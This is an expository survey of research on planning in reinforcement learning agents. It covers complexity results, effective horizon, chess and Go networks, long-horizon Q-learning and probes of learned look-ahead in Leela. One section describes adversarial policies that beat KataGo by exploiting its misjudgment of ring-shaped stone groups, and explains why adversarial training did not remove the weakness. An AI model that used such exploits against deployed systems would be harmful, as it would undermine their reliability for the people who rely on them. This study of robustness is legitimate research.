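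### Comparing models, policies and values

Feng and Zhong's two examples give the following results:

| Problem | Rules of the environment | Best policy | Best action values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | constant depth | constant depth | P-complete |
| 3-SAT | constant depth | NP-complete | NP-complete |

From these and some broader families of problems, they propose a hierarchy in which the model is easiest to represent, the best policy is harder, and the best value function is hardest.

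Part of this holds in general. Once the value of every action is known, comparing all pairs of values at once identifies the best action with little extra computation, as long as there aren't too many actions. A policy is therefore never much harder to represent than the values behind it.

Feng and Zhong acknowledge exceptions to the claim that the model is easiest. In a world with complicated rules and no rewards, every value is zero and every action is equally good. They consider such cases pathological, but milder versions seem common. A thermostat's reward depends on the temperature of a room, which can be easy to control even though the movement of the air is very hard to predict. The argument from averages is strongest when rewards depend only on a simple feature of a complicated world and that feature follows simple rules of its own, because values can then be simpler than the world.

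The hierarchy also concerns the difficulty of representing the rules, not of using them. A model-based agent with a small, accurate model still has to compute a choice from it, and Feng and Zhong treat errors in that computation separately.

*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives an earlier, similar example. The state is a string of bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever all the bits are 0. The agent can reach 0000 from 0110 in one move but can never reach it from 0111, because flipping two bits always leaves an odd number of 1s. A state therefore has value exactly when its number of 1s is even, and constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need exponentially many gates to compute this. That result is proved without any assumption about P. The policy is again easier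 to compute than the value, since flipping any two of the 1s is a best move whether or not the agent can reach all 0s.

Feng and Zhong object that this kind of gap may not matter for neural networks, whose units can add up many inputs at once. They show that networks with a constant number of layers can represent the values in Zhu and colleagues' broader family of problems, which relies on majority votes, so they turned to P-complete and NP-complete problems.

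Dong, Luo and colleagues had already found a gap in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). According to Zhu and colleagues, the state in their example is a single number between 0 and 1, and the graph of the transition rule has a few straight pieces, but the graph of the best action values needs exponentially many. Repeating a simple rule can create this many pieces. If each step folds the line once, ten steps can produce about a thousand.

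Feng and Zhong looked for the same hierarchy in four simulated control tasks, including humanoid walking and pole balancing. They trained an agent on each task, recorded up to 300,000 steps of its behaviour, and trained networks of several sizes to predict the next state, the reward, the agent's action and its value. They divided each error by how much the quantity normally varied. In every task and at every network size, the error was largest for the value, smaller for the action, and smallest for the next state and reward.

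This fits their theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The best policies for these tasks are unknown, so the researchers used a trained agent's policies instead. They also tested the model on only one step, but a planning agent would have to apply it many times, and its errors could build up. Finally, a larger error in the values doesn't mean the agent ranks its actions badly.

### Approximate answers can be hard too

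An agent rarely needs an exact value or the best action. But Liu and colleagues prove that in some problems no fast parallel method can find even an approximately good action, assuming as before that P contains inherently serial problems.

Their environment gives the agent a circuit of alternating AND and OR gates and the circuit's input. A gate's depth is the length of the longest path to it from the input. The important quantity is the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1. A simple chain of k gates, all of which output 1, sits next to this circuit.

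The agent first picks a gate from either the circuit or the chain, which removes the other. At each later step, it can pick another gate from the one it kept. If every gate it picked outputs 1, its reward is the depth of the deepest one picked; otherwise it gets nothing. The most the agent can get is therefore k if it chooses the chain, or the depth of the deepest gate that outputs 1 if it chooses the circuit.

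Suppose the depth is 100. In separate trials, we offer a perfect agent a choice between the circuit and a chain of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It will choose the circuit up to a length of 64 and the chain from 128 onwards, so we learn that the depth is between 64 and 128. An agent that guarantees only a tenth of the best possible reward might switch anywhere between about 10 and 1,000, but this would still give us an estimate within a fixed factor of the true depth. We could run all the trials at once, so a fast parallel agent would give us a fast parallel way to estimate the depth.

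Lefteris Kirousis and Paul Spirakis proved in 1988 that estimating this depth to within any fixed factor is P-complete. So for any parallel decision rule and any fraction of the best reward, however small, there is an environment of this kind in which the rule earns less than that fraction. The theorem applies both to agents that compare learned values and to agents that output an action directly.

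This rules out the strongest form of the case for escape, which is that an agent can always find a reasonably good action by a shallow computation because it needs only a rough ranking. The proof again relies on an option with a known payoff, here the chain.

### What the theorems leave open

Like the results about Rule 110, these theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show that an agent would often meet one of the bad environments. Liu and colleagues accept that some applications can tolerate very poor results if they are rare. In any single environment with no randomness and a fixed starting state, the best sequence of actions is a finite list that an agent could memorise.

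The theorem on approximate choices also allows for amortization, because it applies only to circuits that a simple procedure can write out for each input size using very little memory. Training a network isn't a procedure of that kind. Liu and colleagues suggest that a long serial training process might discover a good policy, which could then be compressed into a faster one. Nobody has established whether fast networks of the required kind exist for their problem at every size.

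Liu and colleagues offer only an informal argument that training itself must be serial. To estimate a return without bias, a learner needs the reward at each later step, and if the environment has no shortcuts, the learner must go through the earlier steps first. It can collect many runs in parallel, which makes the average more reliable, but each run still takes just as long. Liu and colleagues say they tried to find or prove rigorous limits on training and failed.

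An agent can also do more serial work when it chooses. Besides writing out its reasoning, it can use a network that repeats its layers, or a recurrent network, which feeds its own output back in as it processes each new input. Either network could evaluate the circuit gate by gate before the agent chose, but it would still be running the computation, as a Transformer does when it writes out the steps of Rule 110.

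Some experiments suggest that serial computation matters in ordinary control tasks. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Kevin Wang and colleagues, in which a network with eight layers of 256 units controlled a simulated humanoid better than a shallower but wider network with four layers of 4,096 units. The theorem might explain this, but Liu and colleagues admit that it doesn't strictly apply to an agent trained this way. Deeper networks might also be better for other reasons, such as learning more useful features.

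### Decisions that are easy in practice

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) compiled 155 common test problems for *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* to find out why standard methods succeed on some problems and fail on others. They took 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen's computer-generated game levels and 33 from simple grid worlds, and none involved chance. A program listed every state in each problem, up to tens of millions, so the researchers could calculate the true values exactly.

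They then calculated what each action would be worth to an agent that took it and afterwards acted completely at random. In about two-thirds of the problems, always choosing the action with the highest random-play value was optimal, even though these values are poor forecasts of what a skilled agent will earn.

Suppose the left door leads to a room with three boxes containing 9, 0 and 0, and the right door leads to a room with three boxes that each contain 2. A random player would earn 3 on average by going left and 2 by going right, while a skilled player would earn 9 or 2. The random-play values don't match what the skilled player would earn, but they correctly favour the left door. If the boxes on the right each contained 4, the random-play values would be 3 and 4, and an agent that trusted them would wrongly choose the right door. Looking one step further ahead would correct this, because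 the agent would compare the best box in each room instead of the average.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this property with the performance of PPO, a popular method that learns a policy directly. They gave it five million steps of experience on each problem:

| Is it optimal to follow random-play values? | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

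PPO solved 77% of the problems in which the actions with the highest values under random play were also the best actions, and 29% of the others. When it solved one of the others, looking a few steps ahead and then using random-play values would also have been enough.

The effective horizon turns this into a measure of difficulty. It is roughly the number of steps an agent would have to search exhaustively if it judged the positions at the end of its search by random play. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, define a version that also covers environments with chance:

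H = min over k of [ k + log_A(1/Δ_k²) ]

A is the number of actions, and k is how far ahead the agent looks. With k = 1, the agent takes the action with the highest random-play value. The gap Δ_k is the smallest difference, across all states, between the highest action score and the next lower one. Total reward lies between 0 and 1. H is the smallest result among the values of k that lead to optimal choices.

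The gap matters because random play gives noisy estimates. Distinguishing two averages that differ by 0.1 takes on the order of 100 runs, and a difference of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000. With four actions, k = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the effective horizon is about 4.3. The experience needed grows roughly as the number of actions raised to the power of the effective horizon, which is 400 here, multiplied by some smaller factors. In the worst case, where only one sequence of actions earns a reward, the exponent is the full length of the task. For 50 steps and four actions, that gives about 10³⁰.

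The argument from averages works even when there are many possible futures, because estimating an average takes a limited number of runs however many there are. But each run still has to go through the process step by step during training.

It also shows that a simple policy can be hard to learn. In a version of Feng and Zhong's circuit problem, ten nodes sit in a line, each depending on the one before, and the output is 1. After a correct first move, a random player has to pick the right node nine more times in a row, with a one-in-ten chance each time. Random-play values therefore favour the correct first move by only a billionth of the reward. A random player also has a one-in-ten chance of getting the first move right, so unless the agent can apply what it learned from smaller circuits, it may need about ten billion attempts to see its first reward, even though the rule it has to learn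 can be stated in one sentence.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the stochastic version on the same 155 problems, with a 25% chance at each step that the environment would repeat the agent's previous action. In more than half of them, choosing actions by their random-play values achieved at least 95% of the best possible return, and many others needed only a few steps of look-ahead. They also built a learning method, SQIRL, that explores at random and then applies only a few rounds of Q-learning-style updates. SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85% of the cases where both PPO and DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, found one, and in none where both failed. It failed on some problems that one of the others solved, so the effective horizon doesn't account for everything these methods can do.

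A later paper, *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025), found a related pattern in 140 small, randomly generated decision problems. It studied the policies a sequence-predicting model produces when asked for behaviour that leads to success. Such a model can rate an action by what usually followed it in the past, even if the agent will now behave differently. The paper calls this mismatch incoherence, and it tended to be greater in problems with a longer estimated effective horizon. The problems had at most 122 states, and a correlation doesn't show what causes the mismatch, but the result supports the idea that random-play values mislead agents much more in some problems than in others.

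The 155 test problems aren't a random sample of decisions either. People designed most of them as games or exercises, and Laidlaw and colleagues had to be able to list every state. They limited each task to between 10 and 200 steps, shortening some to keep the number of states manageable. A short effective horizon in these problems therefore shows that much of what agents learn to do in practice requires little foresight, but this may not hold for a decision whose consequences depend on a long irreducible process, especially if the agent can also choose a safe alternative.

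## How much look-ahead does training replace in practice?

A program could list every state in those 155 test problems, but chess has far too many positions for that. Strong chess programs have traditionally relied on searching possible continuations, so chess is a good test of how much look-ahead a well-trained network can do without. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to replace a leading program's search with a network that only scores moves.

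### Twenty-four years of search

Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million games on Lichess, a free chess website, and used Stockfish 16, a top chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, or action values, in a dataset called ChessBench. A single processor would need about 8,864 days, or 24 years, to compute them all.

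Transformers were then trained to predict these values from a position and a move. To play, the program scores every legal move and picks the highest. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans in blitz (fast games) on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Fewer than 2% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so memorization alone doesn't explain this result.

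This agent acts without look-ahead, but all of its training labels came from Stockfish, a program that searches. Stockfish also sometimes chose the agent's moves during play. Its labels gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, so the network wasn't trained to prefer a mate in three moves to a mate in five, and the agent could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. A discounted return would have favoured the faster mate. Ruoss and colleagues addressed this by running Stockfish whenever the network scored its top five moves above 99%. If Stockfish also evaluated the position as won, the agent played Stockfish's move.

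The rating of 2895 also holds only against humans. Against other programs on Lichess, the network reached 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. In their own tournament, the network again scored 2299, while Stockfish scored 2711 with the same 50 milliseconds per move that it had when labelling the training data. A player rated 412 Elo points below an opponent should expect to score fewer than 10 points in 100 games.

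The network took 57 milliseconds on average to choose a move, and Stockfish took about 1.5 seconds. At that rate, the network has to choose roughly half a billion moves to save as much time as Stockfish spent on the labels, not counting the time spent training the network.

Using more search to label the training data didn't help. Ruoss and colleagues tested this with a smaller network and a tenth of the games. When they gave Stockfish 500 milliseconds per move instead of 50 to produce the labels, the network's puzzle accuracy went from 84.0% to 83.3%. The network was probably limited by how much it could learn from the labels rather than by their quality.

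### An exchange rate between training and search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training it takes to replace a given amount of search in Hex. In this game, two players take turns placing pieces, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero.

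In this method, a program plays against itself. At each move, a tree search improves on the network's choice, and the network then learns from the resulting games. The next search starts from a better network, so the results of many small searches accumulate in the network's weights. Jones used searches of 64 nodes in training, where a node is one position in the tree, and then had the trained networks play with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. With one node, the network evaluates the current position without looking ahead.

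On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training computation reduced the computation needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, with no loss of strength. Cutting computation during play by a factor f therefore takes about f^0.85 times as much training computation. If the network stays the same size and this rate holds over the whole range, replacing a 64-node search with a single evaluation takes about 34 times as much training, and replacing a 512-node search takes about 200 times as much.

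Jones had expected that much less run-time computation than that would be enough to replace training. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve choices across all the positions that might come up. Extra training can still be worthwhile for an agent that will make millions of similar decisions, while search makes sense for a single unusual one.

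Jones's best agents matched a program that plays perfectly on the small 9×9 board, so the rate may differ in harder games. The rate also applies only to removing search from play, because every network had learned from 64-node searches. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similarly regular gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but warns that they may not carry over to Go, chess and shogi, which have larger boards and many more possible moves. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites Jones's result for the trade between training and search.

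### The same network with and without search

In chess, the most direct evidence comes from running the same network with different amounts of search. Ruoss and colleagues did this with AlphaZero and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained by the same method. Both programs produce a probability for each move and a value for the position. The simplest way to play is to choose the most probable move. A program can also use the rules of chess to look one move ahead, trying each legal move and choosing the one that leads to the best-valued position. The full version runs 400 simulations, each of which explores a line of play and usually adds a new position to the search tree.

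| How the program chooses | AlphaZero | Leela (T82 network) |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable move | 1777 | 2292 |
| Best value after one move | 1992 | 2418 |
| 400 simulations | 2470 | 2858 |

Leela looking one move ahead came within about 50 Elo points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so a better network replaced most of what search had added to the older program. The two networks also differ in size and design, so we can't credit training with all of this. Using 400 simulations still added 440 Elo points to the one-move version of Leela, enough to expect about 93 points from 100 games against it. A better network also improves the search, which uses the network to decide which moves to explore and how to score the positions it reaches.

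Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, tested a newer 243-million-parameter network of the kind they train for Leela. It scored 2347 by choosing the most probable move and 2385 by looking one move ahead. That first move of look-ahead added only 38 points, compared with 126 for the T82 network and 215 for AlphaZero, but it still cut the failure rate on puzzles from 6.5% to 2.4%.

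This network uses no look-ahead, but its training data also came from games played with look-ahead. Monroe and Chalmers used 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself, with about 200 positions per game and a search of 600 nodes per move, for a total of roughly 60 trillion nodes.

The network's design also mattered. Without any look-ahead, Monroe and Chalmers's network matched the puzzle score of the 270-million-parameter ChessBench network with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. They attribute much of this to how their network represents relations between squares. A bishop affects distant squares on its diagonal more than most of the squares beside it, and their design makes such patterns easy to learn.

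A network can judge a position better than a very long search. In one game between chess engines, Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break through. In a single judgment of the whole position, Monroe and Chalmers's network gave a draw a probability of 76% and put 93% on the only move that draws. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated its own side as clearly winning. It kept a winning evaluation for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. Search does badly here because every line it examines looks good for the stronger side, though none breaks through the fortress. This is only one position, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

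### Longer checkmates

When a network fails without search, the problem may be irreducible, meaning it has no shortcut, the training may have been too short or of the wrong kind, or the architecture may be unable to compute the answer. These causes are hard to tell apart. If a person or a short program can find the answer with little work, the problem isn't irreducible. If more of the same training fixes the failure, the network was undertrained. If a new architecture fixes it with the same training, the old architecture was the limitation. The best evidence for irreducibility would be that the number of serial steps needed keeps growing with the length of the problem, regardless of the network or how long it trains. Even this wouldn't be proof, because someone might later find a better method.

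Forced checkmates are a natural place to look, because their length is known. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tested Leela's BT4 network, a Transformer with 15 layers. In a mate in five, the player has to force checkmate within five moves, whatever the opponent does. BT4 chose its moves without search:

| Moves to checkmate | Accuracy |
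|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 70.7% |

The test used 20,000 positions for each of the mates in one through four and 5,000 for mate in five. Accuracy falls steadily as the mates get longer, as it would if each extra move required a computation step that the network lacked.

But the figures may have another explanation, because Lin and colleagues don't specify whether BT4 had to find every move of the solution or only the first. Suppose it had to find every move, and that a mate in five becomes a typical mate in four after the correct first move. Then the chance of finding the first move in a mate in five is 70.7 divided by 77.6, or about 91%. The same calculation gives 87% for mate in four and 92% for mate in three. The first move would then be about as easy to find in a mate in five as in a mate in three, and accuracy would fall mainly because longer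 solutions have more moves to get wrong. If BT4 only had to find the first move, then that move does get harder to find in longer mates.

BT4 sometimes misses a win that takes only one move. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White can checkmate at once with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 29% and preferred a pawn capture, at 36%. When they removed one of White's other pawns, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 92%. A program that tried each legal move would find this checkmate immediately, so neither the length of the calculation nor irreducibility can explain the mistake.

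Depth makes some difference to chess networks. Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. If a shortage of serial steps were the main problem, the 32-layer network should have done better than the 16-layer one, although it may have been harder to train, and its layers had to be narrower to keep the number of parameters the same. Small differences here probably mean little, since the 4-layer network did worse than the 2-layer one.

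A better experiment would train networks of several depths on the same positions and score only the first move of each checkmate. If deeper networks solved longer mates and extra data didn't help the shallow ones, serial computation would be the likely limit. But chess has a fixed board, so the experiment couldn't test the worst-case theorems.

### Rings of stones in Go

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. Strong Go programs misjudge cyclic groups, whose stones form a closed ring. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent program that exploits this weakness to beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. One of the paper's authors, an experienced Go player, learned to do the same without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

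The attack worked even when KataGo used up to 10 million visits per move, where a visit is one pass of the search through a position. This is likely because KataGo's search depends on its network. If the network scores a threatened ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine the moves that capture it, and may detect the threat only when it's too late to save the stones.

Irreducibility isn't a plausible explanation here, because amateur players easily learn to recognise these shapes, according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The researchers also tested whether the architecture was the cause. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might have trouble with a large ring. The researchers trained a professional-strength Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and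 cyclic attacks beat it too.

KataGo's developers added adversarial training, in which a program trains on positions from attacks like these, but programs trained this way still didn't learn the feature reliably, so a simple lack of examples doesn't explain the failure either. The 2024 paper suggests self-play as a likely cause but hasn't shown that it is. A program that only plays copies of itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so neither side learns to punish the mistake. One way to test this would be to train the same network from the start against varied opponents and then look for new attacks.

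A bad value estimate does less harm if the search continues until it settles the result. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested solvers that search this way on seven problems from a well-known book by the Go master Cho Chikun, which ask whether a group of stones can survive. The solvers misjudged the values of rare patterns, perhaps only because they had seen too few of them, but for two of the problems they found answers that differ from the book's. KataGo has to move after a limited search, so its choice still depends on the network's estimates of the positions where the search stopped.

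### Learning over long horizons

The chess networks all learned from search, whereas Q-learning has to pass long-range values back from one state to the next. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested how well such methods handle long tasks. The agents learned offline, from a fixed set of recorded experience. The simulated tasks included moving several cubes into place with a robot arm and steering a humanoid through a giant maze.

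Park and colleagues tried three value-learning methods and one that imitates recorded behaviour. None solved all four main tasks, even with a billion recorded steps, about a thousand times the usual amount, and all failed completely on the hardest cube task. Making one method's network 35 times larger helped on some tasks, but not enough to master them. With data from the same source, the same methods could solve versions with fewer objects, so the data was probably not the main problem.

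To find the cause, they built a much simpler task, the combination lock. It has a row of states, and in each one, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Every step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches the end. The correct action in each state is picked at random and then stays fixed, so the agent has to memorise the sequence.

They compared two versions of Q-learning on this task. The first uses the one-step update from the junction example. The second adds up 64 recorded rewards and then the value of the state 64 steps later:

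target = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆₄ + (best value in the state reached)

In a lock with 4,096 states, information about the end reaches the start through about 4,096 links in the one-step version and 64 in the other. The true values are the same in both versions, so any network that can represent them in one can also do so in the other. On long locks, the one-step version's value estimates had much larger errors, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little.

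That result suggests that the training method was the problem. A list of correct actions solves the lock, so it isn't irreducible, and a network of the default size did much better with 64-step targets. The cause is less clear for the robot tasks, because on some of them agents also needed a separate policy for choosing subgoals, such as an intermediate position to aim for. Park and colleagues propose that the mapping from a distant goal to the next action is too complicated to learn directly. Their method, which uses subgoals and multi-step targets, was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, but it didn't master all of them.

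Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, explain how the errors build up. Take a fixed path of states with no discounting and no chance. Let ε_t be the error in the agent's value at step t, and let e_t be the mismatch between that value and its one-step target. The target is the true reward plus the next value, so its only error is the next value's error. This gives ε_t = e_t + ε_{t+1}. Applying the rule again at each later step, until the end of the path, where the value is known exactly, gives

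ε_t = e_t + e_{t+1} + … + e_{H−1}

where H is the length of the path. If each value is 0.01 above its target, the first value on a path of 4,000 steps is 40 too high. If the mismatches are random and independent, they partly cancel and the typical error is about 0.6. In either case, training can bring every mismatch close to zero and still leave large errors at the start. The fall in performance on the lock shows that some of these errors changed the order of the actions.

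In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the error of one-step learning rose about a thousandfold when the lock grew from 512 states to 4,096. The longer path has eight times as many mismatches to add up, which explains only an eightfold rise, so the mismatches themselves must have grown more than a hundredfold. All the runs stopped after a million updates, and a longer lock may need more updates before information from the end reaches the start. Too little training may therefore account for part of the failure, and running one-step learning for longer would help to show how much.

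A multi-step target includes the effects of any mistake the recorded agent made within those 64 steps, even though the best policy would have avoided it. Xu and colleagues' method extends a target through a recorded action only if that action's current estimated value is at least as high as that of the best of several sampled alternatives. It succeeded 74% of the time on average across six groups of simulated robot tasks, compared with 49% for the best method with fixed-length targets. Most of its targets (77%) still covered only one step, so the gain came from choosing which ones to extend. Its weakness is that it makes this choice using the same values it is trying to correct.

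Cutting a long task into short pieces can also remove information the agent needs. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that good and bad policies can look identical to an agent that learns only from fixed-length segments, even with unlimited data and no randomness. For example, two roads might look the same for ten steps while only one leads to a prize at step twenty. An agent that compared ten-step segments, without carrying back any value from beyond them, couldn't tell which road to take.

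### Why reasoning models work through steps

Reasoning models, which became common in 2025 and 2026, are language models trained to use long chains of thought. At run time, they do some of the work that the ChessBench network avoids.

Jones's explanation of the exchange rate suggests why working through a problem when it arises can be worth the extra computation. A chess network meets the same kind of problem at every move, so training it can save as much computation over many games as the training used. People ask a language model about all sorts of problems, including new ones, and its developers can't prepare an answer to each. Working through the steps when a question arrives takes more computation per answer, but it only has to solve that question.

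A reasoning model can also adjust how much it computes, writing a few lines for an easy question and several pages for a hard one. The longer text adds serial computation. BT4, by contrast, uses the same 15 layers for a mate in one and a mate in five. Park and colleagues compare chain of thought to the subgoals in their robot tasks because both break a difficult problem into simpler ones.

More steps don't guarantee a good search. *TsuGO* (2026) tests language models on Go life-and-death problems and analyses a sample of their wrong answers. Misreading the stones at the start was relatively uncommon. More often, the model never considered the correct line of play, accepted a weak line as decisive, or lost track of the position as it worked through the moves. Extra steps let a model look ahead, but it still relies on judgment learned in training to decide which moves to follow and when to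 stop.

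## Do agents trained without a model predict consequences anyway?

"Model-free" describes only how people trained an agent. The agent may still have learned to predict consequences, because doing so helped it choose well. For example, a chess network that chooses a move in one pass may work out some of the later moves inside its layers. It doesn't write down intermediate steps as a reasoning model does, so a reader can't see whether it looks ahead.

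Some researchers test whether agents trained without a model predict consequences by searching particular networks for signs that they represent future moves. Others have tried to prove that any sufficiently capable agent must know how its environment works, whatever its design.

### Reading future moves from a network

When a neural network processes a position, each layer produces a new set of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate model, to predict some fact from these activations. If a probe can predict the move a player will make next turn, the activations contain enough information to work out that move.

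If a probe can predict later moves from a network's activations, that alone is weak evidence that the network looks ahead. The probe might be computing those moves itself from activations that only describe the current board. For example, the network might represent the squares a rook attacks now, and the probe could use this to predict where the rook will go later. The network might also contain information about later moves without using it to choose. To find out whether it uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the choice changes.

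In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did both with Leela's T82 network, a 15-layer Transformer. They switched off the search and studied only the network that gives each move a probability. This network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could guess that they should look for a future move on the square where the piece would land.

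Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for those. Of the rest, they kept the about 22,500 that Leela solved. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, because they count each player's turn as one move.

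Given the first move, a probe of the chess network Leela predicted the landing square of the third with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so most of the accuracy came from what Leela had learned, not from the probe itself. The 92% applies to difficult puzzles that Leela solved and that had a single best line, so it doesn't measure how often the network represents future moves in an ordinary game.

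### Changing the activations

To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding a piece. They picked changes that strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then used a method called activation patching, in which they ran Leela on the original position but replaced the activations of one square at one layer with those from the changed position. If the correct move became less likely, that square had held information the network needed.

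At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. The log odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a drop of 1.88 would take a move from 50% to 13%. The researchers also patched the 61 other squares, except the first move's landing square and the square they had changed. Even the most damaging of the 61 in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take a move from 50% to about 37%.

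They also found a route by which the third move influences the first. In a Transformer, attention weights control how much information each square takes from every other. A single weight in one part of layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Setting just this weight, out of about 1.5 million, to zero lowered the first move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to below 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights in that part of the layer to zero had a much smaller effect. The single weight mattered less in most puzzles, so the network probably has other routes too.

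Other parts of the network link squares according to how a particular piece moves, such as squares a knight's jump apart. To stop the network from working out what the third move would lead to, the researchers blocked the information leaving that move's landing square through the links for the piece being moved, whether a knight, bishop or rook. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested, while blocking the links for a different piece had little effect.

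These experiments are good evidence that Leela represents its own later move and uses it to choose the first, but they don't identify the algorithm. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply didn't land on the same square as the first move, so part of the mechanism may be specialised for sacrifices.

Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares several lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended their work and found evidence that Leela does consider several. The network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but this ability varied greatly from one position to another.

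### Did the network learn this from search?

Jenner and colleagues point out that T82, like the other chess networks, learned from the results of tree searches. It therefore isn't a clean example of an agent trained without a model, and it may have learned to look ahead because it was trained to imitate a program that does.

The puzzle game Sokoban provides a better test. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues found that a Sokoban agent plans internally, even though it learned by a model-free method. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) also found planning in a Sokoban network. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), the mechanisms both groups identified affect what the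 networks do, so the evidence isn't just a correlation. An agent can apparently learn to plan without copying a search program, at least in a game with simple, fixed rules.

### A solution found and then dropped

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues fed the activations after each layer of Leela into the stage that normally produces the final move probabilities. This gave the move Leela would play if the remaining layers did nothing. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first after a middle layer but not after the last one.

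The study collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using filters like Jenner and colleagues' to select positions that call for look-ahead. Probes could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles Leela solved. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, so the look-ahead seemed to be working. But in 68.3% of the puzzles, Leela's final choice was a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

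Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions, where 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice. They tested this by altering the activations at layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had missed before the change, but missed 129 that it had solved.

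This supports their explanation, but with the same change Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, so some of the improvement may come from making Leela more aggressive in general rather than from letting it play a solution it had already found.

Leela's value estimates were more reliable than its choice of move. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move as more likely to win than the position after the move it chose. Comparing those two values would have corrected the choice, but that requires a step of explicit look-ahead.

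### Tracing one decision in BT4

Lin and colleagues tried to follow a decision through all of BT4, a newer Leela network. They replaced the computation in each layer with an approximation made of many simple parts, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. There were two kinds of feature, which averaged 4.15 and 3.73 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons.

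Some features are easy to label. One is active only on the opponent's knights. Another seems to mark squares where the opponent's queen threatens immediate checkmate. Such a threat existed 67% of the time when this feature was active, but the feature was active for only 10% of all such threats. The label is therefore approximate, and other features may cover the remaining cases.

Lin and colleagues switched off features one at a time to find out which ones affect a move, and recorded the change in the move's probability and in later features. They then connected the important features into a pathway from the position to the move. They did this for the position in which BT4 preferred a pawn capture to an immediate checkmate with the queen.

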